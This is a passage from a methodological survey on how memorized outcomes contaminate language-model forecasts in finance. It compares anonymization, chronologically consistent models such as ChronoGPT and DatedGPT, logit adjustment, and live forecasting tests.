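Hiding the company's identity raised the returns from trading on GPT-3.5's labels before the cutoff, but it should have lowered them if the labels had mainly reflected memorized returns. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's interpretation of a headline. In their example, the headline is that Google will announce its results for the third quarter of 2019 tomorrow, which is neither good nor bad news. Memory of the poor results might lead the model to label it "bad", which would help a backtest, but general knowledge that Google did well in 2019 might lead it to choose "good". Glasserman and Lin assume that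 memory of the outcome can only raise returns, so they conclude that distraction lowered returns by more than memory raised them.

Part of this distraction is still look-ahead contamination, because the knowledge that Google had a good year comes partly from later text. The same may be true of a headline about Pfizer's plan to buy the drug company Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 labeled the headline bad news for Allergan when the name was visible and good news when it was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%. If the model's knowledge of the collapse influenced the "bad news" label, later information made the forecast worse.

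The advantage of anonymized headlines is also less clear than it looks from the average returns, because returns from the anonymized headlines varied more from day to day. Dividing each average by the standard deviation gives almost the same result for the scraped headlines, 0.141 anonymized and 0.136 original. For the Thomson Reuters headlines, it gives 0.170 anonymized and 0.139 original.

Glasserman and Lin suggest that GPT-3.5 was overconfident about companies it knew, but the gains and losses on individual trades give little support to this explanation. In the scraped headlines from before the cutoff, the average loss was 242 basis points when the original led to a wrong trade and the anonymized version to none, and 97 basis points in the reverse case. But the first case made up 1.70% of headlines and the second 20.48%, so the smaller losses added up to nearly five times as much. In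 the Thomson Reuters headlines, the trades that only the original version led to gained slightly more than they lost. These figures don't translate directly into daily portfolio returns.

There is somewhat stronger evidence that distraction is worse for large companies. In a regression of returns on the labels, anonymization raised the slope from 15.7 to 20.9 for Thomson Reuters headlines before the cutoff, a highly significant change. For the scraped headlines, which mostly concern much smaller companies, the slope rose only from 45.9 to 49.3, which could be due to chance.

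### Whether the model still recognizes the text

Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from passages from 100 autumn 2019 earnings calls, and GPT-4 identified 70% of the firms. When they removed product names too, it still identified 61%. With only 100 calls, the nine-point drop could be due to chance. Longer passages made the companies easier to identify, which is a problem for anyone who scores whole transcripts.

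Dates were also hard to hide. Sarkar and Vafa took 50 calls from each year between 2003 and 2022, removed every year and month name, and asked GPT-4 to guess the year. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.79 with the true years. For calls spread evenly over 20 years, that implies a typical error of about three and a half years once any systematic bias is corrected. This would often be enough to tell a call made before the financial crisis from one made well after it, though not to identify the exact quarter. A model could then apply hindsight about the period to a company it doesn't recognize.

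The clues that remain after masking matter most in central-bank documents. Removing the Federal Reserve's name from a statement hides little, because the subject and wording still identify it. The date is the important detail to hide, but the interest rates and economic conditions in the text are strong clues to it.

Masking has worked no better on newer models. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, masked the names of companies and people in 327 full transcripts. A model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to download, gave the exact stock ticker for 66% of them. None of the masked transcripts it identified contained the ticker.

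Efe and colleagues then tested how much recognizing a company could help the model predict restatements, which are corrections to published financial reports. They compared each call before a restatement with two similar calls from other companies. The model's AUC was 0.665 with the full masked transcript and nearly as high, 0.651, with only the company's name and the date of the call. Memory of the restatements may explain some of the second score, since the model was released in 2026, after all of them. But a simple regression on public company data also scored 0.651, so the model may mostly have used the name to infer what kind of company it was.

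A model can also recognize a company without recalling its share price. Dehkordi and colleagues showed models masked news about S&P 500 companies and asked them to pick the right company from four in the same sector. Three commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 28%. The models' interpretations of news published before the market opened had a correlation of about 0.075 with the overnight price move, but almost none with the move during the rest of the day. If the models had recalled the day's return, their interpretations should have correlated with both moves. An open model that picked the right company only 32% of the time showed the same pattern, so recognizing the company probably didn't cause it.

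Stronger masking works better. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could name the company in 66.9% of transcripts after masking based on entity recognition, but in only 9.0% after neutering. It dated 2.8% of the neutered transcripts to within about a week. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might recognize more. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) used a harder test, in which ten leading models tried to identify stocks from the masked inputs of its stock-trading benchmark. The best model included the right ticker among five guesses only 10.2% of the time, close to chance.

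### What hiding costs

Measuring how much forecast accuracy is lost to anonymization requires documents whose outcomes aren't in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues used 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, all after GPT-4o-mini's stated cutoff of October 2023. The model estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year, first from the original transcript and then from the two anonymized versions.

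A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade for original transcripts, 4.7 points for transcripts anonymized with entity recognition, and 4.9 points for neutered ones. In regressions that included the original score and one of the scores from anonymized transcripts, only the original score helped predict downgrades. The larger GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini gave broadly similar results.

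Anonymization can remove the context needed to interpret an announcement. If a struggling retailer announces 10,000 job cuts, its finances may be getting worse. The same announcement from a very profitable technology company may be a sign of careful cost control. After anonymization, both become "FIRM 1 announced it will lay off NUMBER 1 employees", and the model has to treat them alike.

Wu and colleagues describe the loss with a short model. Let R be the score from the original text and A the score from the anonymized text, both adjusted to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is their correlation, then

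A = ρR + u

where u is the part of the anonymized score that is unrelated to the original one. Suppose also that the outcome depends only on the original score:

Y = μ + βR + ε

Here μ is a constant and ε is the part of Y that neither score can predict. Regressing Y on A gives a slope of ρβ instead of β and multiplies R² by ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, anonymization keeps 90% of the slope and 81% of the R².

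The estimated correlation for downgrades was about 0.90, so the model predicts that the slope will fall from 6.1 points to about 5.5. The actual slopes of 4.7 and 4.9 were lower, though within the margin of error. The second equation is more questionable because it assumes that anonymized text contains nothing useful that the original score missed, which rules out a harmful distraction effect.

The assumption fits the downgrades but not share returns. When Wu and colleagues compared the tone of earnings calls with returns on the announcement day, anonymization reduced the slope by only about 6%, and the anonymized score helped explain returns even when the regression included the original score. Hiding the name may have removed some distraction, or both scores may contain random error that averages out when they are used together.

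Adding each company's existing credit rating to the regression might also be an easy way to recover some of the performance lost on downgrades without naming the company. The name can reveal that rating to the model, and the study's control variables include size, debt and bankruptcy risk but not the rating itself.

### Lost evidence and changed interpretations

To find out which words mattered, Wu and colleagues masked all but one category at a time. Keeping only the numbers and dates raised the slope from 4.7 to 5.8 points, close to the original 6.1, and so did keeping only the names of people and organizations. Keeping only place names raised it to 4.9. An economist who forecasts credit risk could therefore hide the names and keep the numbers. But exact sales figures can identify a company, so it seems sensible to round them or describe them in words, as Dehkordi and colleagues do.

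Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score each transcript on ten factors that S&P uses, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote a passage to support each score. This revealed two kinds of change:

- **Evidence displacement:** the model drops a reason or supports it with a different passage. After entity recognition, only 34% of the reasons concerning competitive position still rested on the same passage.
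- **Interpretive distortion:** the model quotes the same passage but gives it a different score. For several factors, including liquidity, the estimated risk rose by three to four percentage points, so anonymized companies looked more likely to be downgraded.

They then divided the loss in R² between the two by building one score that changed only the evidence and another that changed only the interpretation. Because the effect of each change can depend on which comes first, they averaged it over both orders. Displacement accounted for about 41% of the loss and distortion for about 59%, with nearly the same split for both methods of anonymization.

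The exact shares deserve some caution because a model can choose a different quote when it processes the same text twice. An economist who repeats this analysis should run the model twice on the original text to measure how often this happens. Even so, checking that the important sentences survive anonymization isn't enough, because the model may interpret them differently without the names and numbers around them.

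### The anonymization gap

The cost also varies from one document to the next. Wu and colleagues measure it with the anonymization gap:

gap = |A/ρ − R|

Dividing by ρ corrects for the average shrinkage, so the gap measures how far a document departs from the usual pattern. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the original score is 1. An anonymized score of 0.9 then gives a gap of zero, while an anonymized score of 0 gives a gap of 1, which means the model scored the document quite differently once it was anonymized.

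If these departures are symmetric and unrelated to the original score, the anonymized score's slope for documents with gap g is

β / [ρ(1 + g²)]

A gap of 1 therefore halves the slope compared with a gap of 0. In the data, the slope fell as the gap grew, as expected. Over both periods, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap reduced the slope by about 37% after entity recognition and 24% after neutering.

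An economist can compute the gap for any collection of documents because it requires no data on outcomes. For documents from after the cutoff, a large gap suggests that anonymization removed useful information or changed its meaning. For earlier documents, it could also mean that anonymization stopped the model from recalling the outcome, as intended. The economist can't tell from the gap alone which of these happened, so dropping every document with a large gap could remove those where anonymization worked. A small gap doesn't rule out contamination either, as the Kodak case shows.

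### What a drop in performance can show

Glasserman and Lin found that hiding names could help, while Wu and colleagues found that it hurt. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the text predates the model's training cutoff. Glasserman and Lin's clearest gains were on text from before the cutoff, where the model's knowledge of later events could mislead it, while Wu and colleagues measured the harm on text from after it. In Glasserman and Lin's study, scraped headlines from after the cutoff also gave better results with the names left in, though not significantly.

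The studies also differ in what they hid and what they forecast. Glasserman and Lin hid one company and its products but left the numbers, and they forecast returns over about a day, for which a company's financial background may matter little. Wu and colleagues also hid numbers and people, and they forecast credit downgrades, for which that background matters a lot. When they used headlines to forecast returns, the original text did only slightly better than the anonymized text. The results still conflict on the Thomson Reuters headlines, where hiding the name seemed to help even after the training cutoff. That result is only borderline significant, and one version of GPT-3.5 appeared to have been trained on some news up to April 2022, so memory may have affected part of the test period.

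Both sets of results fit a simple account of the difference between the two versions:

original − anonymized = memory removed + useful context removed − distraction removed

Memory and context raise measured performance, and distraction lowers it. If performance drops after anonymization, the cause could be lost memory, lost context or both. If it stays the same, these effects may have canceled out. If it rises, removing distraction helped more than losing memory and context hurt, but memory may still have contributed to the original score.

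Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference in performance between the original and anonymized texts as an upper bound on look-ahead contamination. Wu and colleagues object that the difference also includes the effect of lost information, but that alone would only make the bound too high. Distraction is a more serious problem because it can make the difference smaller than the contamination. The difference also misses any memory that survives anonymization, since that memory improves the model's performance on both versions.

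A better approach is to anonymize documents from after the cutoff as well. The model can't remember what followed those documents, so the difference in results between the original and anonymized versions reflects only context and distraction. Subtracting this difference from the one before the cutoff isolates the effect of later knowledge, provided context and distraction from earlier knowledge matter equally in both periods. In Glasserman and Lin's scraped headlines, the original version trailed the anonymized one by 5.89 basis points a day before the cutoff and led by 5.23 after it, which implies that later knowledge lowered the original version's returns by about 11 basis points a day. In the Thomson Reuters data, the same calculation implies that it raised them by about 3. The first estimate is only just significant and the second isn't, so even this design gives no consistent answer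 with 314 trading days after the cutoff.

Context bias also makes the condition unlikely to hold exactly. A company's name provides less useful context after the cutoff than before it, and the calculation counts this difference as memory.

If performance doesn't drop after anonymization, the result is equally hard to interpret. In *The Information Content of News Embeddings*, Chun He (2026) studied forecasts based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. Most of the forecasts' success in predicting the next day's return came from the type of event, such as an analyst's downgrade, which remains visible when the company's name is removed. Anonymization may then barely change performance, even if the model has memorized a good deal about the company. The memorized information could still affect forecasts of returns over several months, for which the company's identity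 was more important.

In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026), masking six types of detail in merger headlines lowered a model's score by only 0.014, from about 0.138, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a tenth of the original score, but well within the margin of error. The predictive words were mostly verbs and nouns about the deal.

An economist who uses anonymization should begin with the mildest grade and strengthen it only until a strong model can no longer identify the company or the period. The test should use both the model that produces the signal and the strongest other model available, because a weak model can miss clues that a stronger one would recognize. The economist should also ask the model for a forecast from the name and date alone, as Efe and colleagues did. If that forecast is nearly as good as the one from the document, the backtest provides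 little evidence that the model learned anything from the text.

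## Using models trained only on earlier text

A chronologically consistent model, which some sources call a "point-in-time" model, learns only from text available before a fixed date, so it never learns about later events. Anonymization instead leaves that knowledge in the model and tries to stop the document from triggering it. ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, which served as baselines on the Federal Reserve documents, are series of chronologically consistent models. An economist can also use them to extract the text signal itself, so that the backtest needs no correction for memory. But they are far smaller than the leading commercial models, and their cutoffs are only as reliable as the dates on their training text.

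### Building a dated series

The developer collects dated text, chooses a series of cutoff dates, and trains one version of the model for each. Sarkar (2024) released one of the earliest series, *StoriesLM*. For the first edition, Sarkar trained a model on American newspapers from 1900, then trained each year's version further on the next year's newspapers, up to 1963. The second edition has 125 versions, including *StoriesLM v2 2021*. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) built another early series, *Time Machine GPT*, which was meant to keep out later changes in language as well as later facts.

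He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, introduced ChronoBERT, which turns a text into an embedding, and ChronoGPT, which can also generate text. Training for both began with 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers from before 2000. Each later version continues training from the previous year's model. Together, these updates use a further 65 billion tokens from 2000 to 2024.

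*DatedGPT* trains a separate model from scratch for each of twelve cutoffs, each on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger model, PIT-4B, on 1 trillion tokens of web text in date order and saved a copy after each year of text.

| Series | Parameters | Cutoffs | Training | Longest input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
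| StoriesLM, first edition | 110 million | 1900–1963 | Continued each year | 512 |
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 1999–2024 | Continued each year | 1,024 |
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | 1999–2024 | Continued each year | 1,792 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | From scratch for each cutoff | 2,048 |
| PIT-4B | 4.2 billion | 2013–2024 | One run in date order | 2,048 |

Training each model from scratch takes more computation than continuing to train an earlier one, about 2,000 processor hours per DatedGPT model, but every version gets the same amount of training. With continued training, later versions have processed more text and may read better for that reason alone. Mistakes in the training text also carry over to later versions. For example, if an article from 2005 slips into the text for 1999, every version from 1999 to 2004 contains information from 2005.

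PIT-4B's versions also differ because Kelly and colleagues gradually reduced how strongly each batch of text changed the parameters over the second half of the training run. This usually improves a model, and the 2024 version had the full benefit while the earliest versions had none.

*TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate small model on each period's text, then combines only the models whose text is no newer than the date in question. On a test of 10,000 questions, this gave roughly 15% fewer answers that didn't fit the date, but it slightly lowered general accuracy. Since the newer models are excluded, the remaining inconsistent answers probably have other causes, such as outdated facts.

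### Instruction tuning without later knowledge

Instruction tuning follows pretraining and trains the model on sample questions and answers. Most of the public samples come from recent models or present-day writers, so this stage can introduce knowledge that the developer kept out of pretraining.

To deal with this, He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, used GPT-4.1 to screen samples for anything that people didn't know about, or didn't yet consider important, before 2000. They kept only the samples that passed with the highest confidence score, about 425,000. These are safe for every ChronoGPT version, since the earliest cutoff is the end of 1999. He and colleagues suspect that using the same samples also made the versions more alike.

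Kelly and colleagues used a looser filter, which removes facts that could become outdated. They told the filtering model to keep the statement that React 18, a programming tool, introduced a certain feature, because that will always be true. But React 18 came out in 2022, so a 2013 version of their model tuned on this sentence would learn about software from nine years later. That probably does little harm when forecasting share prices. Still, a filter for a backtest should remove any fact that nobody could have known at the time, even if it will always be true.

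*DatedGPT* makes new samples from each year's web pages. A recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turns a page into questions and answers using only words from that page and a fixed list of connecting words. A script then rejects any sample that breaks this rule. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar restriction for a model with a 1913 cutoff. The rule is stricter than asking a model to spot later knowledge, but it doesn't prevent a sample from using permitted words to state later facts. For example, a page from October 2016 about the US presidential race could contain every word needed to report who won. Such errors are probably rare, but the script couldn't catch them.

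### Sending each document to the right version

The backtest gives each document to the latest version of the model whose training text ended before the document's date, so the 2019 version handles all news from 2020. Its training text contains nothing about the jump in Kodak's shares that July, but also nothing about Covid-19, which investors knew about by then. The National Bureau of Economic Research edition of Kelly and colleagues' *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes monthly versions, which would reduce this gap in background knowledge to about a month, but the other edition describes yearly ones.

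Anything the economist fits to the model's output must also use only data from before the forecast period. In He and colleagues' test, a regression links the embedding of a company's headlines to its return on the next trading day. They fit a separate regression for each month and forecast with the average of the coefficients from all earlier months. Each day they rank the companies by forecast, buy the top tenth and sell short the bottom tenth.

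Averaging coefficients in this way only works if each number in the embedding keeps roughly the same meaning when the version changes in January. That is plausible with continued training, but not with models trained separately, such as DatedGPT's. For those, the economist should run all the earlier documents through the current version and fit the regression again. This creates a smaller problem, because the current version's embeddings of old documents may reflect what happened afterwards. Those outcomes were public by the forecast date, so this isn't look-ahead contamination. But the regression may come to depend on information about outcomes that the embeddings of new documents won't contain.

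### Checking the versions for leaks

He and colleagues gave each version of ChronoGPT unfinished sentences about six changes of US president and six major events, such as the Enron scandal and the release of ChatGPT. The versions got 77 of 78 answers right for presidents who took office before their cutoffs and 4 of 78 for presidents who took office after them. All four came from the 2017 to 2020 versions, which named Donald Trump for 2025, probably because he was the latest president in their training data. None of the 76 answers about events after the cutoffs was right. After instruction tuning, no version got a president or event after its cutoff right.

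These results rule out a large leak, but the test could easily miss a small one. It counts only the most likely words, and it covers facts far more famous than a company's quarterly results. A few hundred misdated articles could teach a model about some of the outcomes in a backtest without changing its answer about the president.

The conference poster for *DatedGPT* uses a finer measure, the probability that each version assigns to a telling word. For a sentence about the biggest concerns for the US economy in 2020, the 2020 version gives "Covid" a probability of 0.264. A clear rise in that probability in a version from before 2020 would be a warning sign, even if another word were still more likely. Luo and colleagues test more widely, with 2,344 historical events. For a backtest, the economist should also test each version with recall queries about the outcomes it will have to forecast.

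Misdated text is the most likely source of a leak. Software may record the wrong date when it digitizes a printed page, as He and colleagues point out. Only dates that are too early cause leaks, because they put later text into an earlier version of the model. *DatedGPT* avoids most of this risk by using the date on which an automated program copied each web page. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016. ChronoGPT's training text includes such pages only from 2013 onwards. Its earlier versions depend on dates recorded in archives, so they need the most checking.

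Date checks can't detect hindsight in how the text was chosen, as in the earlier example of news about surviving firms. He et al. selected their training text with a quality filter released in 2024, so recent ideas of good writing influenced which documents from the 1990s the model learned from. Nobody has tested whether this affects forecasts.

### Little early text and weak comprehension

Little text is available for early cutoffs. The first ChronoGPT version was trained for about ten passes over its 7 billion tokens, and the first ChronoBERT for more than 70. ChronoGPT's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, leveled off at 37% despite further training on the same text. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model of about the same size, scored 48%. For older periods, Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a series called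 Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, that was trained on 80 billion tokens. By comparison, Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion.

More recent cutoffs allow better models. Kelly and colleagues argue that avoiding look-ahead contamination now reduces performance very little, and this is nearly true on HellaSwag. PIT-4B's 2024 version scores 72.2% there, compared with 76.0% for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of similar size trained without date limits. But on easy school science questions, it scores 54.4% and Gemma scores 81.8%. Gemma-3-4B is small by current standards, so PIT-4B trails the best commercial models by much more.

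These models also have short input limits. A full earnings call or set of Federal Reserve minutes usually runs well past 2,048 tokens, so the economist has to split the document or use only part of it.

He and colleagues argue that a regression fitted to a model's embeddings can make up for the model's weak comprehension. The regression learns from past returns which patterns in the embeddings matter. Their results on share returns support this argument. On news from 2008 to July 2023, ChronoBERT, with 149 million parameters, produced a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, against 4.90 for Llama 3.1, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. Even the StoriesLM version trained only on text up to 1963 reached 3.42.

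However, a regression can only use distinctions that the embedding contains, and it needs many past outcomes to learn from. Daily returns on thousands of shares provide enough, but the Federal Reserve issues only eight statements a year, so an economist studying those depends much more on how well the language model itself can interpret them.

Weak comprehension is also a bigger problem when the model has to label the news itself. When He and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned ChronoGPT to label headlines favorable or unfavorable, the resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.95. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one from the embedding test, which used different rules for choosing shares, but larger models did better on the same labeling task.

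### Comparing the measured premiums

He et al. conclude that look-ahead contamination is modest when models predict returns from news. *DatedGPT* finds a premium of 26.4 basis points per standard deviation for models whose training data covers the outcome. The table gives the Sharpe ratios from the main comparisons.

| Test | Trained only on earlier text | Training covers the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
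| He and colleagues, embeddings | ChronoGPT: 4.92 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters): 4.90 |
| He and colleagues, labels | ChronoGPT: 0.95 | Llama-3.2-3B: 1.76; Qwen-1.5-1.8B: 1.53; Llama-3.2-1B: 0.38 |
| *DatedGPT*, labels | DatedGPT: 3.20 | DatedGPT's 2024 version: 3.65 |
| *DatedGPT*, labels | PIT-4B: 3.37 | PIT-4B's 2024 version: 3.52 |

ChronoGPT's tie with Llama 3.1 suggests that memory is not a large advantage. In the March 2025 draft of *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, however, ChronoGPT had only 124 million parameters and scored 4.48, significantly below Llama 3.1 (p = 0.027). An economist could have attributed Llama's lead to later knowledge rather than to its size. The lead disappeared when He and colleagues trained a larger ChronoGPT for longer, on text that still ended before the outcomes.

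The draft's figures also imply a standard error of about 0.22 for the difference between two such Sharpe ratios, so the test would often miss a gap smaller than about 0.5, or 10% of Llama's score.

He and colleagues divide ChronoGPT's Sharpe ratio of 0.95 by the larger models' ratios of 1.76 and 1.53, and conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the larger models' performance would remain without leakage. This is reasonable if a more capable model with no memory of the outcomes would do at least as well as ChronoGPT. But the Sharpe ratios are uncertain, with standard errors of roughly 0.25 for a sample of sixteen and a half years. Llama-3.2-1B also scored well below ChronoGPT even though its training covered most of the outcomes, so differences in ability can easily outweigh any benefit from memory.

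*DatedGPT* reduces this problem by comparing versions of the same size. Its regression on two scores, described earlier, covers 61,290 sets of daily company headlines from 2014 to 2024. Leaving out the constants, it is

r = β₁S_early + β₂(S_late − S_early) + u

where r is the next day's return, S_early is the score from the previous year's version, and S_late is the score from the 2024 version. The premium of 26.4 basis points is β₂ times the standard deviation of the difference between the scores. Rearranging the equation shows what β₂ measures:

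r = (β₁ − β₂)S_early + β₂S_late + u

β₂ is the weight on the later version's score when the regression also includes the earlier version's score. It can be positive even if neither version contains any information about the future. If two equally good analysts score the same headlines but make different mistakes, their scores together will predict returns better than either score alone, and the regression will give both a positive weight.

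This effect is large in *DatedGPT*. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two scores. The earlier version's score alone was associated with a return 28.3 basis points higher per standard deviation. If the later version's score alone had been associated with the same increase, each score would have received a weight of 28.3/1.56, or about 18 basis points per standard deviation. The reported premium would still have been about 19 basis points, because the difference between the scores varies slightly more than the later score does.

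The later version's score on its own was associated with 33.0 basis points. The better estimate is therefore that the backtest was inflated by 33.0 − 28.3 = 4.7 basis points, or 17%. This estimate is imprecise because each of the two figures has a standard error of more than 2 basis points. For PIT-4B, the same comparison gives 32.7 − 29.6 = 3.1 basis points. The reported premium is 40.1 basis points, which is more than the later score's entire effect.

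Measured this way, the studies disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. But He and colleagues also compared versions within their series, and the 2024 ChronoGPT did not do best on older news. Switching versions each year beat most of the single versions, including later ones. He and colleagues suggest that a model interprets news best when its training text comes from the same period, since phrases such as "supply-chain disruptions" change meaning over time.

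The difference in methods may explain why DatedGPT's later version gained and ChronoGPT's didn't. A regression on embeddings fits patterns that hold across thousands of headlines, and the memory that one company's shares jumped on one day isn't such a pattern. A model that chooses the label itself can use that memory directly. The results for PIT-4B fit this explanation. In *DatedGPT*'s label test, PIT-4B's 2024 version did slightly better than its earlier ones. Kelly and colleagues instead averaged PIT-4B's embeddings of each company's news over a month and used them to build portfolios for January 2014 to May 2020. The final version had no clear advantage in that test, even though it had also trained on the most text, but little more than six years of monthly returns could have been too few to detect a moderate advantage.

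DatedGPT's models also had more opportunity to memorize company news. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, whereas ChronoGPT's 65 billion new tokens were spread over 25 years.

Factors other than memory may explain part of the 4.7 basis points. The average score on general language tests rose from 39.4 for the 2013 version to 41.8 for the 2024 version, so later versions may be slightly better at reading. *DatedGPT*, however, argues that better training data is an unlikely explanation, because each version received the same amount of text. The 2024 version also has background information from the year of each headline, some of which was already public when the headline appeared.

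An economist could check this with news from after both cutoffs. If the 2019 version beats the 2018 version on news from 2020, that advantage can't come from remembered outcomes. Any extra advantage on news from 2019 would suggest memory of outcomes or more recent background knowledge.

These premiums come from models with at most a few billion parameters. A leading commercial model can memorize far more, so the economist can't assume that subtracting 17% from that model's backtest removes all the contamination.

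### Adjusting a large model with two small ones

Training a leading model again for every year would cost far too much. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, leave the large model's parameters alone and adjust its output instead. They tune one small model on material to forget, such as news from after 2010, and another on material to keep, such as earlier news. At each step, every model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The adjusted score is

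ℓ_adjusted = ℓ_large + α(ℓ_keep − ℓ_forget)

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. In terms of probabilities, this becomes

P_adjusted ∝ P_large × (P_keep / P_forget)^α

Suppose someone asks which company Pfizer might buy in 2016, the year it bought the drug maker Medivation. Assume there are only two candidates and each name is one token. The large model gives Medivation a probability of 0.8 and the other company 0.2. The "forget" model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the "keep" model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, Medivation's weight is 0.8 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.13 and the other company's is 0.2 × 0.9/0.4 = 0.45. Medivation's probability falls from 80% to 23%, and with α = 2 it falls to about 2%. Another form of the method bans the tokens whose probabilities are highest in the "forget" model relative to the "keep" model.

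The method matched or beat earlier ones on MUSE, a general benchmark for removing knowledge from models. Merchant and Levy also tested it on large corporate takeovers, using Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and two tuned copies of the 4-billion-parameter version. They selected 41 takeovers that the large model had memorized and the small one mostly hadn't, and divided them into two groups. Tuning on questions and answers about the takeovers to be forgotten made the large model name their targets much less often. The large model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, barely changed with the formula above (77.9 to 77.6) and fell to 75.1 with the ban.

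The takeover test is much easier than a backtest. Merchant and Levy knew which facts to remove and tuned the small model on exactly those facts. In a backtest, the economist has to remove everything after a date, including facts nobody thought to list. Merchant and Levy also left out takeovers the small model already knew, because tuning would have changed its output less.

In their other finance test, Merchant and Levy asked Gemma to choose airline shares. They trained the "forget" model on reports on Southwest and United for 2014 to 2016, and the "keep" model on reports for 2022 to 2024. The adjustment changed Gemma's choices, but here it suppressed old information in favor of new, the opposite of what a backtest needs. They didn't test whether the method removes look-ahead contamination from return forecasts.

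The method requires the large model's logits, which many commercial services don't provide. It can't help with embeddings, because it changes only the output. Merchant and Levy warn that it can become unstable when the small models and the large one use different answer formats. With models of these sizes, it adds about 30% to the computation for each token.

Choosing α is harder in a backtest than on MUSE, where a model retrained without the unwanted text provides a reference for comparison. If α is too low, some memorized information still affects the forecasts. If it is too high, the model may avoid the true outcome more often than a forecaster of the period would have. Its forecasts would then covary negatively with the surprises, which is still contamination by Sarkar and Vafa's definition because the covariance isn't zero.

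## Designing and reporting a backtest that can be believed

Even after an adjustment like Merchant and Levy's, a large model may keep some memory of the outcomes, and an economist can't check this directly. The surest protection is to forecast outcomes that the model can't have learned, because they came after its training cutoff or haven't happened yet. Such a test needs no correction for memory, but few of these outcomes are available, so most studies will also need a backtest on older documents.

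### Forecasting what has not happened yet

Even when a backtest uses only data from after the model's training cutoff, the economist may already know the outcomes. Someone who tests an older model in December 2026 knows what happened in 2024 and 2025, and may choose a prompt or a sample that suits those years. A live test prevents this because the economist records each forecast before the outcome exists. Because all their models came out after their news sample ended, Dehkordi and colleagues also pre-registered a forward test, fixing the method in advance for news published after the models' release.

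Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, ran a live test called LiveMacroEval. Language models with web search estimated sixteen US indicators, such as inflation, payroll employment and housing starts. They updated each estimate hourly, from the last week of the month being estimated until the official release. The main results cover releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. When the researchers let a model continue for five days after a release, its estimates jumped to the published figure, so the test had to stop before the release.

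The benchmark is the median forecast in a Bloomberg survey of economists. For each release, X̂ is the model's last estimate, Xᶜ is the survey's median, and σ is the usual size of surprises in that indicator. A regression on earlier data gives β, the effect of a surprise of size σ on S&P 500 futures. The model's estimate then implies a market return of

r̂ = β(X̂ − Xᶜ)/σ

The researchers compare this with r, the actual return from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after it. The survey itself implies no surprise, and so a return of zero. The score is

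score = (Σr² − Σ(r − r̂)²) / (Σr² + Σ(r − r̂)²)

A positive score means the model beat the survey, and zero means they tied. GPT-5 scored 0.004, which is statistically a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models scored somewhat lower. The models tended to beat the survey on production and housing and to trail it on inflation and consumer spending. In a separate run in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 working alone and 0.020 when run as a team of agents that included an independent checker.

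These scores are low partly because share prices move for other reasons, even within 35 minutes. If surprises explained 20% of the variation in returns, a perfect estimate would score only 0.11. The bigger weakness, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, is the small number of outcomes. The models produced hundreds of thousands of estimates, but sixteen indicators over five months yield at most about 80 releases. In a related betting test, GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets on a single GDP figure.

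A test that excludes memorized outcomes can still reflect one unusual period. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarizes a study by Steven Edwards, in which a model played 100 investors and picked shares after its cutoff. The portfolio returned 29.5% a year, of which 9.65 percentage points remained after adjusting for standard risk factors. But most of the picks were large technology companies, and the test covered an AI-driven rise in their prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a benchmark designed to exclude look-ahead. The agents it tested profited from general market exposure rather than skill.

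### How long a clean test takes

The time a trading strategy needs to prove itself follows from its annual Sharpe ratio. Over T years, the standard error of the average annual return is the standard deviation of annual returns divided by √T, so

t ≈ average return / (standard deviation / √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of returns for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. About half of such strategies would still fall short by chance. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, the expected t-statistic has to be about 2.84.

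| Annual Sharpe ratio | Time until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Time for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 11 months |

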